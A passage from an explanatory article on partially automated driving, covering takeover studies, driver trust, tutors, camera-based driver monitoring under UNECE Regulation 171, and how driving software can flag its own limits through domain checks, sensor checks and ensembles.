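Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, a gap between what the driver expects the car to do and what it will do. The driver sees the bag, knows what it is, assumes the car will deal with it, and waits until it is too late to avoid it.

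The timing that Pipkorn and colleagues measured fits this account. Drivers who said they had trusted the system to handle the object first showed surprise about 7.6 seconds before reaching it, nearly the same as the 7.3 seconds or so for drivers with low trust. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. At 70 km/h, the high-trust driver would be 21 metres from the object when starting to steer, and the low-trust driver 37 metres.

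| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 |
| Object was a dummy car | 30 | 8 |
| Object was a rubbish bag | 46 | 13 |
| High trust | 46 | 21 |
| Middling trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Making drivers hold the wheel made no clear difference to whether they crashed or when they steered. Holding the wheel saves the time needed to reach for it, but the drivers who crashed had lost their time deciding. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that holding the wheel might help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way and the driver resists by reflex.

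They suggest that the delay comes from what the driver expects to see. As a car approaches an object, the object's image in the driver's eye grows slowly at first and then very fast. Someone driving by hand expects to limit this growth, and brakes or steers when it exceeds what they expected. Someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth before acting, because they would see some of it anyway just before the car braked.

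Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the split by trust is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who has just run into a dummy car has a good reason to say "I trusted it". Many of those who crashed had also paid less attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so expectation was probably not the only cause. People on a test track with a researcher in the back seat may also assume that nobody will let them hit anything dangerous, and some may have thought a rubbish bag not worth swerving for, although drivers hit the dummy car about as often. On a real road the figure could well be lower than 28%. It could also be higher, since owners have months to build up their expectations and these drivers had thirty minutes.

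### When the car does something odd

The Volvo's error was to carry on as before, so its drivers had no odd movement to notice. Drivers seem to do much better when the car visibly does something wrong.

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, a BMW study from the early 2020s by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, tested twenty people on motorways around Phoenix, Arizona. They drove with their hands off the wheel at roughly 105 to 110 km/h, and a safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift out of its lane towards the hard shoulder. The car issued an urgent takeover request with the first drift but gave no warning of the second, which therefore appeared to the driver to be a silent failure.

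Every driver caught both drifts. In the 18 drives with usable video, they reacted in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, significantly faster with the warning than without it. Several cars put a wheel over the line, but nobody lost control, and the safety driver never had to step in first.

These were favourable conditions. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention and no other vehicle was nearby. Every participant had also experienced the first drift before the second, so the unannounced drift came as little surprise. The study shows that attentive people can correct a drift they have some reason to expect, but that is far from showing that owners will correct one in everyday driving.

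In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 drivers said that the system was responsible for the driving. Seven of these were among the 11 beginners, and one was among the seven regular users. Four of the 18 believed that the system would always warn them early if they had to intervene. Drivers in Phoenix reacted well despite these wrong beliefs, whereas more than a quarter of the drivers on the Swedish test track crashed even though they had been told the truth.

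Whether the car's own movement revealed the failure seems to have mattered more than the type of failure. A driver can see and feel a drift at once, but a car that isn't going to brake looks the same as one that hasn't braked yet. Researchers distinguish a declared limit, which the maker knows about and puts in the manual, from a malfunction, in which the system does not work as its maker intended. Witt and colleagues cite a 2020 simulator study by DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez that compared drivers' takeovers in the two cases. In principle declared limits should be easier, since a driver can learn them in advance and nobody can learn a list of malfunctions. On that basis the rubbish bag should have been easier than the drift, because it was a declared limit that the researchers had explained, while the drift was unannounced and to all appearances a malfunction.

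This suggests a rule that drivers can follow without knowing the system's confidence: they should act when they would have acted if driving by hand. A driver who would normally have started braking by now should brake, without waiting to see whether the car will. The rule leads to many unnecessary takeovers, because some systems brake later than people do, and it gives up part of the convenience that the owner paid for. It also requires drivers to keep deciding what they would do while the system is driving. But an unnecessary touch of the brake usually does little harm, and the rule works even for failures that no manual lists.

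### Why experience misleads

Owners learn about their cars mainly by using them, and each time the car does something unexpected, they can correct their understanding a little. This works for limits that come up often. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a 2023 experiment, drivers understood better from one drive to the next that the system could not handle every kind of bend, whichever of two displays they had. But when a limit rarely causes trouble, experience leads drivers to believe the system can handle situations that it can't.

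Say that a system fails in 1 of every 500 encounters with some kind of situation, such as a lorry parked partly in the lane. A driver who has had 200 such encounters will have seen no failure with probability

(499/500)^200 ≈ 0.67.

So 67% of drivers have seen no failures. If they meet one such lorry every working day, their encounters span most of a year, and it would be strange if they did not trust the car by then. A driver would need about 1,500 encounters, or more than six years at the same rate, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

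The calculation assumes that every encounter carries the same risk, but failures probably cluster at certain awkward places. A few drivers who pass those places every day would then see the failure repeatedly and learn from it. If the average failure rate stayed the same, the share of drivers who see no failure would be higher than 67%.

The maker is in a much better position. If 10,000 owners have 200 encounters each, there will be about 4,000 failures in total. A company that collects the data can know the problem well even though two-thirds of its customers have never seen it.

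As the system becomes more reliable, drivers learn less from experience about when it fails. If it fails once in 5,000 encounters, 96% of drivers will see no failure in 200. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony, but a more reliable system can still be safer. Suppose, using the test-track figure only for illustration, that 28% of drivers fail to catch a failure when the rate is 1 in 500. If the rate drops to 1 in 5,000 and complacent drivers catch no failures at all, there will still be about 64% fewer crashes per encounter. Greater reliability reduces crashes as long as the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the share of missed failures rises. Crashes may increase if reliability improves only slightly, or if drivers learn to trust the system in easy conditions and then encounter a hard one.

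The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control for six months and found that their knowledge of the technology improved somewhat. By the end, they knew more than people who had received only nominal training but less than a highly trained group, which suggests that six months of driving does not replace training.

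### What training and in-car tutors achieve

Training can also do harm if it overstates what the system can do. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) gave 96 drivers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute a car whose steering assistance the researchers could set to high or low capability. In training, some drivers heard an accurate description of their car, and others heard that it was better or worse than it was. The participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the car either left its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view.

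On public roads, drivers whose training had raised their expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of what the car could do. Yet neither the training nor the car's real capability affected how quickly they responded to the emergency. Some drivers in every group left the braking for the slow vehicle to the cruise control. Drivers learned more from the emergency than from the training. Afterwards, drivers in all groups kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their stated trust in the system did not fall significantly.

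A carmaker can try to teach drivers the system's limits at the moment when they matter. In 2020, Boelhouwer and colleagues tested an in-car tutor designed to do this. Nineteen people learned about the system from the tutor, which used a recorded voice and pictures projected on the windscreen, while another 19 read a brochure about the same system. The tutor introduced each function on a quiet stretch of road. When the car approached a relevant situation, the tutor reminded the driver of the limit, for instance that the cameras do not work well in fog, but never said whether to take over. Afterwards it explained what the driver had got right or wrong.

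| | Brochure | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| First session (tutor on): wrong choices | 34% | 24% |
| First session: left the system on when unsafe | 27 of 95 | 13 of 95 |
| Two weeks later (tutor off): wrong choices | 15% | 19% |
| Two weeks later: left the system on when unsafe | 6 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
| Two weeks later: switched it off needlessly | 7 of 44 | 15 of 44 |

With the tutor on, drivers left the system on in unsafe situations about half as often. They also took over earlier. In the fog, they took over an average of 11.3 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds for the brochure group. For the pedestrian behind the bus, the averages were 6.2 and 3.7 seconds. Only 3 of the 19 drivers with the tutor left the system on beside the bus, compared with 12 in the brochure group.

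After two weeks without the tutor, the overall difference had disappeared. Only 22 of the 38 participants were left by then, so the last three rows of the table are uncertain, but they suggest that the tutored drivers may have become more cautious without becoming better judges. That may be worthwhile, since leaving the system on when it can't cope may be far worse than the inconvenience of switching it off when it could have coped. But a driver who keeps switching it off unnecessarily might eventually stop using it or stop listening to the advice.

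Souman and colleagues describe a more demanding scheme that would start when the owner collects the car. After a short introduction at the dealer's, the car would run in a coaching mode that makes the driver practise switching the automation on and off, with feedback after each trip. A probation period would then last until the driver made few enough mistakes. They also report a case for periodic reminders, since drivers forget limits they seldom meet. In the survey by Mohammad and colleagues, owners who were correct and confident about which features their car had were more likely to mention that they had used the feature, that the car gave clear feedback, or that the dealer had explained it. This is only a correlation, but it also suggests that practice, feedback and explanation may help drivers understand the system.

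The simulator concealed a weakness of tutors. Much of the benefit in the first session probably came from drivers hearing about the right limit just before it mattered, which is close to a warning, though the researchers did not intend it as one. They could arrange this timing because they had written the scenarios. In a real car, a tutor can remind the driver about hidden pedestrians at the right moment only if the car recognises that it is approaching a bus that might hide one, and in that case the car could slow down instead.

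## Keeping the driver watching, and what driver monitoring can detect

A driver must watch the road to judge whether a partially automated car can handle a situation, but watching is dull when the car rarely makes a mistake. Carmakers therefore fit driver monitoring, which uses a camera, a steering-wheel sensor or both to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and warns a driver who seems inattentive. It can check where the driver is looking and where their hands are, but not whether they understand what is happening ahead.

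### How attention fades

Bainbridge's point about vigilance came from laboratory tasks in which people watched for rare signals. Cabrall (2019), in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, compared those tasks with driving and found that ordinary driving does not fit them well, because researchers have not agreed what signal the driver is watching for. Supervising an automated car is more similar, because the drive is long and monotonous, and trouble is rare, may come at any time and from any direction, and needs a quick response.

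Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested this in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the car might miss. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they detected. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which suggests that they were wearing out and not just relaxing. Real failures are much rarer than the hazards in the simulator, and owners have phones to distract them, so everyday supervision could well be worse. But an owner who feels tired of watching can switch the system off and drive.

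Field studies show what drivers do when researchers haven't set them a task. In a study published in 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave 20 volunteers a car each for four weeks. Ten of them had a Volvo S90 with a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. By the end of the month, these ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or letting go of the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

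Another MIT study from 2021, by Alberto Morando and colleagues, analysed where drivers looked around the time they switched off Tesla's Autopilot on motorways, in 290 cases. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. The most frequent and longest were down or towards the centre screen, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 120 km/h to travel 67 metres.

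These were small studies of older cars, and a long glance isn't always dangerous. Drivers may save long glances for empty stretches of road, and Cabrall points out that driving doesn't always require full attention. The change over the month is more worrying than any single figure, because owners keep their cars for years. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates that he relies on the system about 95% of the time. He has had far more opportunity to get used to it than the volunteers did with their Volvos.

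### From the driver's face to a warning

A car with both kinds of sensor turns what the driver is doing into a warning roughly as follows:

1. A sensor in the steering column measures torque, the small twisting force of hands on the wheel. Some cars have a touch sensor in the rim instead, which detects a hand even if it is not turning the wheel.
2. A small camera facing the driver films the face. Infrared lamps light it, so the camera works at night without dazzling anyone.
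3. Software finds the eyes, nose and mouth in the picture and works out from their arrangement which way the head is pointing.
4. It estimates the direction of gaze from the position of the pupils, often relative to the lamps' reflections on the eyes, and checks whether that direction falls on the windscreen, a mirror, the centre screen or the driver's lap.
5. It measures how far the eyelids are open. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of the past minute during which the lids covered at least 80% of the pupils.
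6. A timer starts when the eyes leave the road or the hands leave the wheel, and resets when they return.
7. When the timer reaches a limit, the car gives a warning, which becomes more insistent if the driver does not respond.

The two sensors make different mistakes. On a straight road, a careful driver with a light grip may produce too little torque for the steering sensor to register, while someone reading a message with one hand resting heavily on the wheel will produce enough. A camera can tell these two drivers apart. But when it can't see the eyes clearly, the software must rely on the direction of the head, and a driver can face straight ahead while looking down.

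Earlier versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving required the driver to move the steering wheel periodically, according to TechSpot, but the car now uses an interior camera to check whether the driver is watching the road.

### The trigger times in Regulation 171

UNECE requires a Level 2 system to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Under the original version of Regulation 171, the car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with hands off. It may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. If the driver's hands stay off the wheel, it must add a sound or a vibration within another ten seconds.

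The version that allows hands-free driving has been binding since 26 September 2025, according to a notice by the United Nations (2025). It lets a system stop asking for hands on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In exchange it shortens the time that the driver may look away, as set out in the Spanish edition of the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). The table shows the latest moment for each stage, counted from when the driver looks away:

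| Stage | Hands on the wheel | Hands-free at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 3.5 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 6.5 s |
| Alert to take direct control | 13 s | 11.5 s |
| Car treats the driver as unresponsive | 18 s | 16.5 s |

Carmakers may warn the driver earlier or skip warning stages. If the driver is unresponsive more than once on a trip, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

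In hands-free driving the limit for the first request depends on speed. It is 5 seconds up to 60 km/h, and for a speed *v* between 60 and 130 km/h it is

5 − 1.5 × (*v* − 60)/70 seconds.

At 100 km/h this gives about 4.1 seconds. The limit falls more slowly than the speed rises, so a faster car travels further before the first warning, covering 83 metres at 60 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h. In the roadworks example, the confusing lines became visible 200 metres before the cones. A driver who looked down at that moment at 130 km/h would get the first warning with 74 metres left, or about two seconds.

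If a timer resets whenever the driver looks up, the driver can easily satisfy it without really watching. The maker decides how long a look at the road must last to count in a given situation, but the minimum is only a fifth of a second. Suppose a driver reading a long message gets a request, looks up for half a second and goes back to the message. With a simple timer, the driver would have another five seconds before the next request. Under the 2025 version, the car must repeat the request immediately if the driver looks away again for at least one second within the next two seconds. The instrument panel doesn't count as the road, so a driver who stares at the car's display should get a warning too.

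The 2025 version also covers a gaze that never moves, and this check is about as close as the rules come to testing whether the driver is thinking about the road. An attentive driver's eyes keep shifting between the road, the mirrors and other vehicles. If a hands-free system detects no shift for a "significant" time, which UNECE leaves the manufacturer to define, it must ask the driver to look at the road, even if the driver's eyes are already on it.

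More monitoring is coming. The amendments that Norway had doubts about passed in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Governments have also adopted two UN regulations this year by 35 votes to none. One covers systems that warn drivers who look away for too long (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026), and the other covers drowsiness warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026).

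### What the consumer ratings reward

Approval rules set a minimum, and consumer ratings give makers a reason to exceed it. Euro NCAP, the European programme best known for its crash tests, has scored driver monitoring by camera since 2023. Its definitions from that year distinguish several kinds of inattention:

- one long look away from the road, lasting at least three seconds
- many short looks away that add up to ten seconds within half a minute
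- eyes closed for at least three seconds, which counts as sleep
- no response, meaning eyes closed for at least six seconds or a gaze that stays off the road for three seconds after a warning

The second definition covers repeated short glances away from the road, which a simple timer misses. Someone who repeatedly looks down for two seconds and up for one never reaches a three-second limit, but spends a total of ten seconds looking down in less than 15 seconds. Euro NCAP overhauled its rating for 2026 and still rewards cars that track the driver's eyes and head.

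IIHS rates the safeguards around partial automation. Under its criteria, a good system monitors both the driver's gaze and hands. When the driver looks away or has no hands ready to steer, the car should give two kinds of alert within ten seconds, for example a sound and a message, and within twenty seconds it should add a third kind or begin to slow down. A good system also requires the driver to start or confirm every lane change. Of the 14 systems in the first ratings, in March 2024, none was rated good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor.

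UNECE requires the first alert within five seconds of the driver looking away, which is stricter than the IIHS limit. Its newer rules are less strict than IIHS about lane changes, since they allow the system to start them by itself. The IIHS requirement that the driver confirm a lane change seems better for keeping people involved, because it gives them a reason to look in the mirror, but nobody seems to have shown how much this adds to a good driver-monitoring camera.

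### How drivers adapt to reminders

Reminders can bring a driver's eyes or hands back for a moment, but they need to do more than that. In 2024, IIHS published a study with MIT of 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They covered 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on, and the car gave 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km. Autopilot relied on steering torque to detect the driver's hands, and in roughly half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor. Most drivers quickly nudged the wheel, and the warning stopped.

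With practice, the drivers let fewer warnings reach the more insistent stages, but they did not become more attentive. As the weeks passed, they looked away, let go of the wheel and did other things more often around the time of the warnings, and they took their hands off again sooner after a warning ended. They had learned what the sensor required, which is sensible when the device gives a warning every few kilometres, often when the driver is already holding the wheel.

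Results from fourteen drivers and one make of car can't show what happens with a camera. Drivers should find it harder to pass a camera check by habit alone, because looking at the road is much closer to what the designer wants than nudging the wheel. But a driver can also learn to look up every few seconds without taking much in. In its 2025 rules, UNECE tries to prevent token responses to hands-on requests by requiring systems not to accept a mere tap on the wheel.

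Reminders probably help with the longest lapses. Someone who has been reading for eight seconds will usually look up when the seat vibrates, and that alone might prevent some crashes. Reminders help less when drivers are already looking at the object they hit, as happened on the Swedish test track.

### Drivers filmed asleep

People have been filmed asleep while driving Teslas, even though sleep should be easy for a camera to detect, since closed eyes are much simpler to recognise than a wandering mind. In 2026, NBC News collected 43 videos of Tesla drivers sleeping or not paying attention, 17 of which went online that year. It also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while Full Self-Driving is on. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said, as quoted by Popa (2026) in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers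 were filmed asleep*.

Tesla's manual says that the driver remains responsible, and that the car tracks the driver's eyes, head movements and steering input. But Popa reports that owners have found ways to stop the camera from detecting that they are not watching the road. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, asked the transportation secretary to say by 30 September whether the camera still works when something covers the driver's eyes or the lens.

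The videos can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many hours of attentive driving went unfilmed. A short clip also doesn't establish that the monitoring failed. Even under Regulation 171, which does not apply in the United States, a car could drive on for 18 seconds before it had to treat the driver as unresponsive. But if the owner who says he sleeps in his car is telling the truth, the monitoring either did not detect that he was asleep or did not do enough about it.

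Krishnamoorthi also criticised the message the car had given drivers it detected as drowsy, which encouraged them to "stay focused with FSD". He said this raised "a fundamentally different safety question". A drowsy person who is going to keep driving regardless may be safer if the car keeps steering when they nod off. But supervising is more monotonous than driving, so following the advice could also put the driver to sleep. The message also presents the system as a remedy for drowsiness, although a drowsy driver is unfit to supervise it. Telling the driver to stop and rest would avoid both problems.

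The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved the system in April 2026, after eighteen months of work and 1.6 million km of driving in Europe. Drivers there must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch it on. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests, according to Popa. RDW keeps its assessment confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how thoroughly it tested the monitoring against drivers who try to get round the monitoring.

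### Looking is not the same as being ready

Even a camera that nobody could fool would measure only where the driver is looking. UNECE concedes in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council made this its main objection to the latest amendments. The main safeguard in the new rules is that the driver must look ahead, but a driver can do so while thinking about something else, and current eye tracking cannot detect this.

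*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) separates four parts of readiness that people tend to lump together: where the driver is looking, and whether they understand the scene, intend to step in, and can control the car. These parts develop at different speeds. The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track saw the object but did not intend to step in, because they expected the car to act. They were attentive in the ordinary sense, and a camera would have classed them that way.

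Researchers hope to detect more by combining the camera with other signals, such as heart rate, sweating, brain activity and how the driver handles the controls. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this in a driving simulator. Each participant took over driving both when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly and when a crash blocked the road ahead. Before taking over, they had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task. A wristband recorded their pulse and skin conductance (a sign of arousal), and light sensors on the forehead measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

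The type of hazard affected the takeover much more than what the driver had been doing. With no other task, a takeover lasted about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crash. The conversation and the memory task changed the pedestrian time by less than half a second, which could easily be chance. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, averaging 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s² for the crash.

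A longer takeover is not necessarily worse. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian may have to wait until the person has crossed, while one who steers round a crash can drive on, so part of the difference probably reflects what each hazard required. The other tasks did have some effect. After a conversation or the memory task, drivers' total braking at the crash was about a third lower than with no task. It is unclear whether that was worse driving or just a different way past the crash.

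The body signals gave less consistent results than the driving data and were hard to collect. Azimi and colleagues excluded three participants from the heart-rate analysis because of missing or unusable data, and discarded forehead channels with poor contact. Few car owners will wear a forehead sensor, though a smartwatch could supply some of the other signals.

The driving results from this experiment are average differences between conditions. To use such signals to predict takeovers, a car would have to predict whether one particular driver will manage the next one, which is much harder, and the next hazard is often unknown. If the hazard matters as much as it did here, even an excellent measure of the driver's state would leave much of the outcome unpredictable. Feng adds that researchers should count false predictions of readiness separately from average accuracy. This makes sense because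 wrongly judging a driver to be ready can cause a crash, while the opposite mistake usually leads only to an unnecessary warning.

A car could also ask the driver. Feng imagines a Level 3 car that approaches unfamiliar roadworks and asks its user to pause a film and look ahead. The user glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The user may have understood the scene, or may just be doing what the car asked, and the glance looks the same in both cases. The request also changes what the system measures, since the user might not have looked up without it. A more specific question, such as which lane is open, would test understanding better. But it takes up time and attention that the user may need for the takeover, and Feng notes that nobody has yet established when such exchanges improve takeovers.

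### When the person drives and the computer steps in

Since people are poor at supervising automation, some researchers propose that the person drive instead, with the computer taking over only when monitoring detects that the person is distracted. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues tested this with 91 students in a simple desktop simulator at Delft University of Technology (*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, 2020).

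All of them did a number-memory task on a laptop to one side while travelling at about 70 km/h for less than three minutes. Two groups supervised an automated car, one with a hand on the wheel and one with hands off. One group drove manually with no automation. The other four drove manually with a computer backup. In two of these, the backup took control whenever the driver looked away for too long, keeping the car in its lane and gradually slowing it. In the other two, it intervened only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Two of the backup groups could see on the dashboard when the computer was in control, and the other two believed they were driving an ordinary car.

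Every participant met a fallen tree after about a minute, with roughly five seconds to respond, and a stalled motorcycle a minute later, with about two seconds to respond. The researchers programmed the automation to drive through both obstacles, as if it had failed to detect them.

The supervisors made no response in 16 of 52 encounters (31%). Ten of the 13 hands-off drivers did not respond to the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. Only 2 drivers in each group did not respond to the motorcycle, probably because those who had just driven through the tree had started to pay attention. Both groups looked away about equally often, so the hand on the wheel did not help by keeping drivers' eyes on the road, but it may have reminded them that steering was their job. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been unsure what responses they were allowed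 to make, which could have affected the hands-off group most.

On the test track, by contrast, holding the wheel made no clear difference. The Swedish drivers had no laptop task and mostly saw the object in time, so they may have needed a reminder less.

The backup drivers seem to have done far better. The researchers judged that they failed to notice or try to avoid the obstacle in only 3 of 102 encounters. The monitoring system classed them as visually distracted for 54% of the drive, close to the 53% for people driving by hand and well below the 75% for supervisors. People who believe they are driving evidently watch the road more, even with a distracting task beside them.

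The collisions tell a different story:

| Group | Encounters | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Drove by hand, no automation | 24 | 0 |
| Backup stepped in whenever the driver looked away | 52 | 12 |
| Backup stepped in only if there was also a danger ahead | 50 | 33 |

Drivers with a backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while drivers with no help hit nothing. Cabrall and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to the simulator. In 18 of them, the software gave control to the wrong party. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the computer.

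One cause was a programming error that doubled the monitoring times. The backup should have stepped in after the driver looked away for 1.5 seconds and handed back control after the driver watched the road for 2 seconds, but the actual times were 3 and 4 seconds. A driver who looked up when the motorcycle appeared had about 2 seconds to avoid it, but might have had to watch the road for 4 seconds before the steering wheel worked. Even the intended 2-second wait would have used up all the time available.

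The version that also checked for danger was in control for only 17% of the drive, compared with 56% for the simpler version. Drivers also got further in the same time, and when they could see its status they rated it 6.3 out of 10, against 3.9. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that it achieved this without harming safety, because drivers spent no more time off the road and felt no less safe. The collision counts make that hard to accept, but because of the faults in the software, they don't prove that it harmed safety either.

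Hiding the backup from drivers, so that they could not rely on it too much, made no measurable difference. Researchers can mislead students about the backup for three minutes, but someone who buys a car with this feature will know it is there and might start to look away more because of it.

A better test would need a backup that can detect the obstacle and a driver who can override it at once. Level 2 cars already let the driver override them by steering, and under Regulation 171 this may take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the force needed to lift 5 kg. The reversed arrangement makes this harder, because the computer steps in when it has classified the driver as inattentive. If the driver then jerks the wheel, the computer has to determine whether the driver has seen the motorcycle or was merely startled, and a camera pointed at the driver's eyes may not be able to distinguish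 the two.

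## How a system can recognise its own limits

An automated system can check itself while it drives. The simplest methods compare road conditions with a permitted list, and the hardest are meant to predict when the software is about to make a mistake.

Researchers judge a method by its hit rate, the share of failures it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of uneventful moments it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging tends to raise both rates, so they often report a single figure called AUROC. This is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen uneventful moment. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect method has an AUROC of 1.

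### Checks against the design domain

Suppose a maker has designed a Level 2 system for motorways, speeds up to 130 km/h, moderate rain at most, and visible lane lines. Several times a second, the software looks up the road type on a stored map, reads the speed and the rain sensor, and measures how much of the lane lines ahead the camera has detected. If any of these is outside its limit, the system prompts the driver to take over.

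The map gives the most notice and the rain sensor gives almost none. With the map, a car travelling at 130 km/h has about 55 seconds' notice when it is 2 km from the end of the motorway.

These checks are easy to run, and engineers can test them one by one, but they cover only the conditions someone thought to list. At the roadworks, the car would pass them all because the map shows a motorway, the weather is fine and the old white lines are easy to detect. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written with BMW, gives further examples of such checks, including a minimum distance to other vehicles and a minimum confidence in detected objects.

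A rule can also cover too short a stretch of the drive. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a highway simulation in which researchers gave a car faulty high-level commands. Conventional safety monitors did not detect these faults, because a command can be safe to carry out and still make the goal of the trip unreachable. For instance, a car might stay safely in the left lane until it is too late to reach its exit. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command before the car carried it out did better.

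### Detecting degraded sensors

A sensor check uses the sensor's own signal. The software might count the pixels that glare has turned pure white, measure the contrast of the camera image, or detect that a radar has stopped receiving echoes from the car in front.

Engineers can also train a network to recognise one kind of damage. Kuhn reports that Jatzkowski and colleagues trained a network on normal and overexposed driving pictures, and that it classified 97% of the test pictures correctly. In a moving car that takes ten pictures a second, however, a 3% error rate would mean 18 wrong results a minute, so the software would have to classify several pictures in a row as overexposed before giving a warning. Kuhn adds that a separate network for every possible fault would become too complex, and that the approach suits only the most critical faults.

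The car can also use the result without involving the driver. Kuhn trained a monitor for each sensor to estimate how likely that sensor was to give good results, then gave the doubtful sensors less weight. This improved object detection by 4.6%.

Sensor checks find problems that a driver cannot see, such as mud on a radar, although American investigators have questioned how well Tesla's cars detect poor camera images. The checks give little warning, because a problem such as glare has to reach the camera before they can detect it. They also miss every case in which the software misreads a clear image.

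### Ensembles and calibration

To catch a misreading, the system needs a measure of its own confidence. Engineers can get one from an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks should give similar answers when the training data clearly determined what to do. Otherwise, their answers depend more on chance differences in training and vary more.

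Here are invented steering angles from five networks, with negative numbers meaning left. The spread is the standard deviation.

| Scene | Five answers | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane | 0.1°, 0.0°, −0.1°, 0.1°, −0.1° | 0.0° | 0.09° |
| Roadworks, networks divided | −6°, −5°, 0°, 1°, −5° | −3.0° | 2.9° |
| Roadworks, all follow the old lines | 0.1°, 0.0°, −0.1°, 0.1°, −0.1° | 0.0° | 0.09° |

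If the system warns whenever the spread exceeds 1°, it will warn when the networks disagree. The warning is badly needed there because the average of −3° follows neither set of lines. In the last row, all five networks make the same mistake, and the numbers are identical to those for a clear lane.

Kuhn tested an ensemble of five steering networks on recordings of BMW test cars. The ensemble had to distinguish the last seconds before a disengagement (when the automation switches off or the driver takes over) from ordinary driving. Its AUROC was 0.635, where 0.5 is chance, and seven seconds before the disengagement its predictions were no better than chance.

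A single network's score can be useful too if engineers calibrate it, which means making the scores match how often the results are right. Suppose a network has to choose between two lane lines and gives them raw values of 4 and 1. A standard formula turns the difference into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4 − 1)/*T*))

With *T* = 1, the score is 0.95. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 results with this score and find that only 820 were right. The network is overconfident. Setting *T* = 2 lowers the score to 0.82, which matches the share of results that were right.

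This formula makes the score more accurate on average, but it does not find any new errors. It lowers all the high scores together, so the cases that looked safest before still look safest. An average can also hide a group with a high error rate. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 results came from ordinary motorway, with 800 right, and 50 came from roadworks, with 20 right. A score of 0.82 is correct for the whole set but about double what it should be for roadworks.

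The central difficulty with self-assessment is that a network's confidence reflects how well the scene fits patterns from its training. Crisp white lane lines fit those patterns very well, even when they lead into a row of cones. The system may therefore give no warning in the situations that most need one.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Perhaps the system could at least detect when a scene is unlike anything in its training data. For each picture, a driving network computes a long list of numbers that summarises the scene. Engineers can fit a probability distribution to the lists from the training data, then flag any new scene whose list is very unlikely under that distribution. They don't need examples of failures to do this.

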